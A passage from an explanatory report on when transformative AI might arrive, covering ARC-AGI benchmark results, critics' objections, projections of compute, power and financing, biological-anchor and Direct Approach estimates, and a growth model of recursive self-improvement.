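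This argument would fail if the harness contained hints about the games, as some harnesses do. In the foundation's early tests, researchers designed harnesses around three public games and tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. OpenAI's two settings are general ones that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Astra also got its 99.9% on games that are not public.

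### Was the objection wrong?

When a model passes a test that a critic expected it to fail, the critic may have been wrong. The test may also have been too narrow to measure what the critic meant, or developers may have added the part the critic said was missing while keeping a language model at the centre.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 came mostly from developers adding what earlier models lacked. Chollet was right that predicting text was not enough, but further training on top of a language model supplied the missing part within months of his calling the approach a dead end. His position seems to have shifted since. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, credits reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It maintains that they work well only where their training covered the subject and answers can be checked exactly, and it expects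 the kind of efficient adaptation that produces major innovations to remain out of reach.

With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly predicted that even a model able to solve the games would need far more exploration than a person. As it played, Astra made up a compact algebra and used it to take notes on objects, rules and planned moves. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs to handle navigation, combat and moving guards in a maze game, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is planning with a world model in LeCun's sense, although the world is a small grid.

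The benchmark may also be too narrow. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Developers had about six months between the benchmark's release and Astra's to train on similar games, and outsiders cannot check whether they did. The private games deliberately differ from the public ones, which would reduce the benefit of such training but not eliminate it.

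Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.46% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72% in November. The leading companies could have caught up so quickly because they share a general advance or because they were all aiming at the same target. A new benchmark would help distinguish these explanations, since models that had only learned this type of game should score close to zero again.

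Models that had been improving quickly on ARC-AGI-2 started below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. But they passed ARC-AGI-3 in about six months, whereas ARC-AGI-1 took about five years. This is presumably in part because far more money and attention now go into passing these benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so six months is fast even for this field.

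It matters little for the date of TAI whether a critic was wrong from the start or developers found what was missing, because the gap closed either way. The distinction matters more for the compute route, because it assumes that compute will remain the main driver of progress. Reasoning training and better memory both needed new ideas, though reasoning training then also needed a lot of compute.

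### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had tried to use language models for routine podcast work, such as editing transcripts, and found that they did not improve with feedback as a human editor would. A new employee is valuable after six months mainly because of what they have learned on the job, whereas a model starts each session with the same parameters. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work, by 2032.

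Two researchers made related arguments in interviews with him. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. In November, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He thought that models generalise much worse than people do, and that a system able to learn like a human was 5 to 20 years away.

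Critics of short timelines often cite these three, but their dates fit a short timeline fairly well. Patel's even odds fall in 2032, Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, and Sutskever's range runs from 2030 to 2045. All three expected researchers to find the missing ideas, and their disagreement with more optimistic forecasters is about how long that will take.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned the rules of each game while playing and used them on later levels, without any change to its parameters. This is some evidence that keeping good records can replace part of the learning that Patel had in mind. However, people finish most of the games in minutes, and each new game starts from scratch. Learning a job takes months, and much of it is picking up what colleagues want without being told. Summaries of old work might become less useful over that time as small omissions add up.

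Some systems do change their parameters as they work. The best entries in the 2024 ARC competition adjusted the model to each puzzle's examples before answering, and reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent from May 2026 that carries learned parameters from one game to the next and scored 63.1% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. That score is weak evidence, because its developer reported it without independent checking and a program that replays human moves can get 100% on the same games. None of the ARC benchmarks comes close to a proper test, which would follow a model through months of the same job and compare its improvement with that of a new employee.

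### Reliability and judgement

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger neural networks would remain untrustworthy and that researchers should combine them with systems that manipulate symbols according to rules. He has repeated the argument through several generations of models. Models have kept improving, so the argument was wrong if it meant that progress would stop, but its claim about reliability has held up better.

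OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users complained about its failures, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using an older Claude model. Although these are only impressions, they show that a model can score perfectly on novel puzzles and still be unreliable in ordinary ways, which is an especially serious problem on long tasks.

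Marcus could also claim some credit for the remedy. Astra's shorthand and the programs it wrote for the maze game are roughly the kind of symbolic reasoning he thought neural networks needed. But he expected researchers to build that reasoning in, and Astra wrote the symbols itself.

Open-ended judgement is harder to test than reliability. Experts disagree about matters such as which research question is worth a year's work or whether a business plan is sound, and it can take years to find out who was right. This makes it hard to build benchmarks for such judgement, or to train models in it by reinforcement learning. If reasoning models are strong mainly where answers can be checked, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues, their weaknesses will tend to be in areas that are also hard to test. Saturated benchmarks would then overstate how close models are to general ability. ARC Prize is considering how to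 measure open-ended innovation in its next benchmarks.

### Physical work

LeCun's objection is now strongest for machines that act in the physical world. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said at the 2026 RAISE Summit that language models were "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video and industrial sensor data. He cited the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

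The claim is too strong as he put it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google built the first Gemini Robotics models on its general Gemini model, so developers probably extended a language model here too instead of replacing it. But sorting parts is a narrow job in a controlled setting. If the rate applies to each part, a line that handles a thousand parts would still have forty failures a day. A household robot would face far more variety, and no widely accepted test of general physical skill exists to show how far away such a robot is.

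How much physical ability matters depends on how AI would transform society. Karnofsky's AI scientist would not need a body if people carried out its experiments, but a system that could do most of the jobs people held in 2016 would need manual dexterity.

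## How much compute could there be by 2035, and would it be enough?

Suppose that language models can become TAI with additions like the ones that got them through the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Whether they do so by 2035 depends on how much effective compute developers can put into a model by then, and on how much TAI requires. Forecasters can estimate the supply from figures for money, chips and electricity. They have much less evidence about the requirement, and have mostly inferred it from the human brain or from how well models imitate human writing.

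### Where the growth comes from

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold). Data on the leading companies' models has been scarce since early 2025, so someone may well have done a larger run without outsiders knowing.

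Training compute has grown because developers spend more, chips deliver more computation per dollar and training runs last longer. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts the combined growth at 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that training runs have become about 20% longer each year. Dividing the combined growth by these two factors implies that spending has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

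Longer training runs will be the first source of compute growth to run out. A 100-day run that gets 20% longer every year would last about a year after seven years. Epoch AI doubts that developers will train for longer than that, because better methods would make the model outdated before it finished training.

Better algorithms account for the rest of the growth in effective compute. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated how much compute newer image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

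Language models seem to have improved faster. Threefold a year is a common estimate, but published figures go up to about sixtyfold. The estimates vary partly because they use different tasks. Alexander notes that the measured rate can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and a hard one. Some authors also count only better architectures and training methods as algorithmic progress, while others include cleaner data or distillation. Distillation helps a small developer catch up but does little for the developer training the largest model, so the highest figures are probably a poor guide to how fast the most advanced models improve.

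### The limits to 2030

Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by then, using about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Training compute would need to grow only 3.3-fold a year from Grok 4 to reach that figure in 2030. Epoch AI estimated separately what each possible bottleneck would allow. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

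| Bottleneck | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
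| Latency | | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

The report projected that power would be the first limit on the size of training runs. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s, with a peak demand of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But the report also projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, training would switch to less precise arithmetic that needs half the energy, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. All US data centres used an average of about 20 GW in 2024.

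Power capacity has grown quickly enough since then to make 6 GW look realistic. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Only part of this capacity is for training. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use has been split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW in 2027 and uses a third of it for training, that would be 4 GW, three years before the deadline.

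Concentrating the power in one place is harder. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW. It was more worried about finding that power than about chips or capital, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. But the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites if the connections between them are fast enough.

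Chip supply also seems to allow a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. By the report's figures, the run would take about 22 million H100 equivalents. If the leading developer has 15% of the world's AI chips and trains on a third of them, the world would need about 440 million, which is 22 times the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, reaching that total would take about three and a half years.

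That growth may not last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is one possible constraint on supply. Its share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This could mean that memory is scarce, or just that newer chips carry more of it.

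### The data shortage

If developers follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens they need grows with the square root of compute. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 40 trillion tokens if all its compute went into pretraining. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need about 800 trillion, and one of 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP about 40 quadrillion.

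Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the total. After allowing for poor-quality text and repeated training on the same data, Epoch AI arrived at its range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. A shortage of data would therefore probably not prevent a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, although it could at the bottom of the range. A run of 5 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP would need twice as many tokens as the top of the range.

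Developers can also generate data by having models solve problems that a program can check, then training later models on the correct solutions. This closely resembles the reinforcement learning (RL) they already do, so a shortage of text would shift compute from pretraining to RL. If Ord is right that RL needs far more compute for the same gain, the shortage would make scaling less productive but wouldn't stop it.

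The "latency wall" is the point at which adding chips stops making a training run faster. It exists because each training step has to finish before the next can start, and in each step data has to pass forward through every layer of the model and corrections have to pass back. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens teach the model little. This limit is too high to matter before 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would reach the bottom of the estimated range for the limit in about 2031 and the top in about 2034.

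Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again found that growth could continue to 2030. It said the most likely causes of a slowdown included a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and a shortage of chips or energy.

### How revenue pays for the next round of compute

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so 6 GW would cost about $230 billion. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, which would bring the cost of 6 GW to $300 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earns nearly that much.

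OpenAI and Anthropic pay for compute partly with the revenue from earlier models, which is one of Qureshi's indirect feedback loops. Their combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024 and grew 4.7-fold in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that it then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The total is a little inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its share.

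Spending on compute has followed. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

Expected revenue can finance more compute before the money arrives. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced $50 billion of investment in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders came to provide nearly all of that sum. Anthropic agreed to lease more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips for five years. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy the chips and will repay the debt from Anthropic's lease payments. Five other companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres and will repay it from rent.

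Lenders had little evidence that Anthropic could keep paying for years, so two of its suppliers took on part of the risk. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the chip loan, and Google gave similar support for the data-centre rent. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the supported debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. The unsupported part is also repaid last, which explains some of the difference.

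Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for now, but Anthropic is a favourable example, because its revenue multiplied several times within months of the deals. If its revenue had grown more slowly, it would still have owed five years of payments on chips that were losing value. Lenders and suppliers who lost money this way would be less willing to fund the next round of compute.

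The largest cloud companies are closer to the limit of what they can fund from their own cash. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios expected them to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. According to Epoch AI, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. The Information argues that capital is already becoming the main bottleneck, and puts the cost of meeting demand in 2030 at about $7 trillion.

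A lack of demand is not holding the loop back. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of renting AI chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold.

### Why fourfold growth cannot last

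OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Together, the two companies used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of that year. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, as it would at those rates, it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

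Even with better chips, spending would have to more than double every year for the world's stock of chips to grow fourfold a year. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, roughly half of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy first.

Revenue leads to a similar conclusion. If AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, as You and Bye point out. They argue that within six years either this growth slows or AI reshapes the economy, but they don't forecast that the tripling will continue.

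The table below compares two paths for the largest training run. In one, compute grows fourfold a year from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025 until 2035. In the other, growth falls to 1.5-fold a year after 2030. The last row extrapolates from the 2024 estimate that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would need 6 GW, and assumes chips keep getting 28% more energy-efficient each year, as they did between 2010 and 2024.

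| | Fourfold throughout | 1.5-fold after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | 5.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Power for the 2035 run | about 4,600 GW | about 34 GW |

The larger of the two runs in 2035 would be about 135 times the size of the smaller. It would need nearly four times the total capacity of all power stations in the United States, which is 1,200 GW. Only the slower path looks possible without an economic transformation, and such a transformation would probably mean that TAI had already arrived.

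Flat spending alone would put compute on the slower path of about 1.5-fold growth a year, without a crash or a ban. Suppose the world's stock of chips has just tripled, so two-thirds of it is new. If annual spending then stays constant and chips improve by 30% a year, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and about 1.4-fold by the fifth. The average over five years is 1.55, ignoring chips that wear out.

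Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stop if spending levels off, since companies can still do research and train new models. Progress would slow down, though, by an amount that depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of twelvefold. Assuming capabilities rise with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would then continue at 60% of its earlier pace. However, researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the pace would fall to about 30%.

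The nine years to the end of 2035 would then produce about as much progress as seven years at today's rate in the first case, and five and a half in the second. Someone who thinks TAI is eight years away at today's pace would expect compute scaling alone not to produce TAI by then in either case.

### Biological anchors

The best-known estimate of how much compute TAI requires comes from a draft report Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy. She reasoned that the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so the amount of computation behind it might indicate how much an artificial version would need.

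She began with an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Each of her "anchors" is a different way to estimate the compute needed for training from that figure or another biological quantity.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
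| Neural network, medium horizon | The same model learns from tasks lasting hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same model learns from tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains did throughout evolution | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that none of these would be enough.

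The lifetime anchor, the easiest to calculate, is the total computation a brain does in thirty years. That is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second the total is about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much without being transformative, so today's methods learn much less efficiently than a child does. The evolution anchor is the highest. As *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains, it counts the computation done by every animal from the first with neurons to modern humans. Cotra's central figure was about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, though Alexander gives 10<sup>45</sup>.

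The neural network anchors get the most weight, and their estimates fall in between. They assume a model that uses about as much compute per second as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it must be trained on. The compute needed for each example depends on the horizon, which is how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. With a horizon of a week, each example takes about 600,000 times as much compute as with a horizon of a second, and so does training as a whole.

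Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution over the FLOP needed for TAI with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and Alexander describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude, so the middle of the distribution is around 10<sup>35</sup>. Cotra then forecast how much effective compute the largest training run would have in each future year. The chance of TAI by a given year was the share of the distribution below that year's forecast, which was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

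In 2022 she revised her own forecast, which is separate from the model's output, to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates how much compute a model would need to write text that is as long as a scientific paper and that a reader could not tell from human work. The estimate does not rely on biology. A model that could do this reliably could presumably also do the thinking that goes into such papers, which would probably make it transformative.

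The method uses the reducible error, the part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove, to calculate how much text an ideal judge needs to tell the model's writing from a human's. The judge knows the exact probabilities of human text and of the model's text. When a human wrote the passage, each token raises the natural logarithm of the judge's odds in favor of that answer by the reducible error, on average. Chinchilla's reducible error is about 0.157 by the corrected fit, so the judge needs 4.6 / 0.157, or about 29 tokens, to reach odds of 100 to 1, which have a logarithm of 4.6. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the error falls to 0.069 and the judge needs 67 tokens.

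The error has to fall to 0.00046 for a paper of 10,000 tokens to fool the ideal judge. If the scaling law holds that far and the ratio of data to parameters stays the same, this takes about 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. But human readers are much worse than an ideal judge, so the Direct Approach includes a factor for how much more text they need. The requirement falls to about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP if they need ten times as much text, and to about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP if they need fifty times as much. Developers could reach the lower figure before 2030.

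Nobody knows the right factor, and varying it from one to fifty changes the compute estimate by almost ten orders of magnitude. The estimate also depends on the scaling law. With a factor of fifty, the original Chinchilla constants give about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, nearly 200 times as much as the corrected constants.

Epoch AI treated the result as closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because a system could transform society without imitating people perfectly. When Epoch added forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms, its model gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033.

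Treating the estimate as an upper limit assumes that the scaling law holds far outside the range of the experiments and that everything TAI needs shows up in text. LeCun would dispute the second assumption. A model might write perfect papers but be unable to run the experiments they describe, though people could run them for it. The method also covers only pretraining. Developers now get much of their progress from RL and longer reasoning, which could make the true requirement much lower.

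### The objections and the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected someone to invent a new kind of AI that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build a useful aeroplane in 1900 at any price but many people could in 1920. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better sooner.

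Alexander replies that as of 2026 no such change has happened, and that progress has mostly stayed smooth and measurable. The only relevant break in the trend he knows of is the faster growth in time horizons after reasoning models arrived in 2024, which he considers too small to count. That is debatable, because reasoning training let models pass tests they had still failed after years of larger pretraining runs. But it built on language models and still used a lot of compute, so it fits Cotra's picture better than Yudkowsky's. Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for the broader argument that TAI would come before the 2050s by one route or another.

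According to Alexander, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, though he admits this may have been luck. Critics have questioned whether evolution gives an upper limit on the compute needed. Repeating evolution on a computer would require a set of possible designs that includes one that works and a practical way to search it, and nobody knows how to specify either.

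The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep improving. He added in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image recognition, and this turned out to be the serious flaw. Cotra had written that she had done very little research on the subject. She started from the AlexNet result and lowered it because she expected progress to be slower on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander compares her rate of about 30% a year with a measured rate of about 200%.

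As a result, Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 would take until about 2042 at the rate she expected, and until about 2032 at the actual rate. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending growth to slow. In 2025, John Crox did the correction properly for an updated version of the model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

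Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close to what happened, which is impressive for a report written before ChatGPT. Her estimate that TAI would require about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP is harder to check. Alexander says that her median of the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that the corrected date fits what people now expect. But if forecasters have become too optimistic, the corrected date is too optimistic as well, and only the arrival of TAI could show whether the compute estimate was about right. The Direct Approach has the same problem. It gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that TAI did not arrive by then is almost no evidence for or against its median of 2033.

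Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used single values where she should have used ranges, which made her model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecasts.

### Supply against requirement

Available and required compute have to be in the same unit to be compared. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was equivalent to 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The next table starts from that figure and uses the slower path for compute, which grows fourfold a year until 2030 and 1.5-fold a year afterwards. It shows when the largest training run would pass a low, a middle and a high requirement, for different rates of algorithmic progress after 2025.

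| Algorithmic gain per year | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2026 | 2038 | 2059 |
| Threefold | 2026 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Sixfold | 2026 | 2029 | 2035 |

The nine dates in the table range from 2026 to 2059, although all of them use the same forecast for chips, money and power. The spread comes from the other assumptions, which matter more than the disagreement about physical compute. If compute kept growing fourfold a year for as long as necessary, the middle date in the top row would move from 2038 to 2033, and the date at the center of the table would hardly change.

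The middle row requires algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling every year until 2035, when algorithms would be about 14 million times as efficient as in 2020. The lifetime anchor suggests that this much improvement is physically possible, since a brain learns with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below the middle requirement. But evolution shaped the newborn's brain, so learning that took place long before birth may account for part of that gap. No one knows how much of the gap engineers can close.

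A slowdown in compute growth after 2030 would also lower the yearly chance of TAI. Suppose someone is sure that scaling will eventually work and considers TAI equally likely to arrive at each order of magnitude between today's effective compute and 10<sup>42</sup>. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, they should expect about a 9% chance of TAI per year until 2030 and about 5.5% per year from then until 2035. The later figure would be lower still if algorithmic progress slowed along with compute. Much of the chance that scaling produces TAI by 2035 therefore falls before 2030, unless AI does enough of the research to speed up algorithmic progress.

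## How could AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine, which could do the same in turn. He called such a machine "ultraintelligent" and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises imply that each machine can design a better successor, but not how much better or how soon. If the first successor is 20% better than the original machine, the next 10% better than that, the next 5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become 50% better than the original. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some other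 input holds research back. The outcome depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

### How the cycle would work

AI companies would approach I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine gradually. While AI can do only some research tasks, people spend more of their time on the others, and those tasks limit how fast research goes. AI can speed up its own progress much more once it can do everything a human AI researcher could do from a computer, because the company can then get more research done by running more copies of the AI instead of hiring more people.

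The chips needed to train a model can run many copies of it at once. Take a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 70B reportedly was, and suppose the training took 100 days. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5 million a second. If each copy produces ten words (about 13 tokens) a second, that is enough for roughly 400,000 copies, though chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training.

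Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also puts the number of copies in the hundreds of thousands, and expects many millions within a few years. The number grows because, under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a hundred times the compute has only ten times the parameters. Each copy then needs ten times the compute to run, so a hundred times the computing power can run ten times as many copies.

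But each copy may do much less than a human researcher in the same time. Reasoning models do better when they think for longer, and the first system to match experts at everything might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts. That would still be a large research staff for one company, and it would grow as the software improved.

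If copies of an AI that does AI research build a model that needs less compute to run, more copies can run on the same chips. If the new model is also better at research, each copy contributes more. If progress keeps accelerating this way while the number of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

### The growth model

Economists often describe technological progress with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software, it can take this form:

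*A*′/*A* = *A*<sup>−β</sup> × *L*<sup>λ</sup>

- *A* is the level of software. If *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful AI work.
- *A*′ is the rate at which *A* is rising, so *A*′/*A* is its growth rate as a proportion of the current level.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, human or artificial.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, the growth rate less than doubles, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
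- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a given amount of labour produces half the growth rate once software has doubled.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or *r*. Doubling research labour multiplies software's growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, while each doubling of software divides it by 2<sup>β</sup> because further progress is harder. Software can therefore double λ/β times before growth falls back to its old rate. If *r* is 2, for example, and a company doubles its research labour, its software doubles twice before that happens.

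With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. With automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips, *L* grows with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies. Replacing *L* with *A* in the equation gives

*A*′/*A* = *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last. Doubling times get shorter if *r* is above 1, which means λ is larger than β, and longer if *r* is below 1. If *r* is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a steady rate.

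Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic because λ then equals *r*. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 2<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 0.87, times as long as the one before. At *r* = 0.7, it takes 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or 1.23, times as long. The table shows how quickly these small differences compound if the first doubling takes a month. Forethought guesses that software might double every month or two soon after full automation, compared with about every six months in early 2025.

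| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Time to 5 doublings (32-fold) | 3.9 months | 5 months | 7.9 months |
| Time to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 months | 10 months | 30 months |
| Time to 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 7.2 months | 20 months | nearly 23 years |

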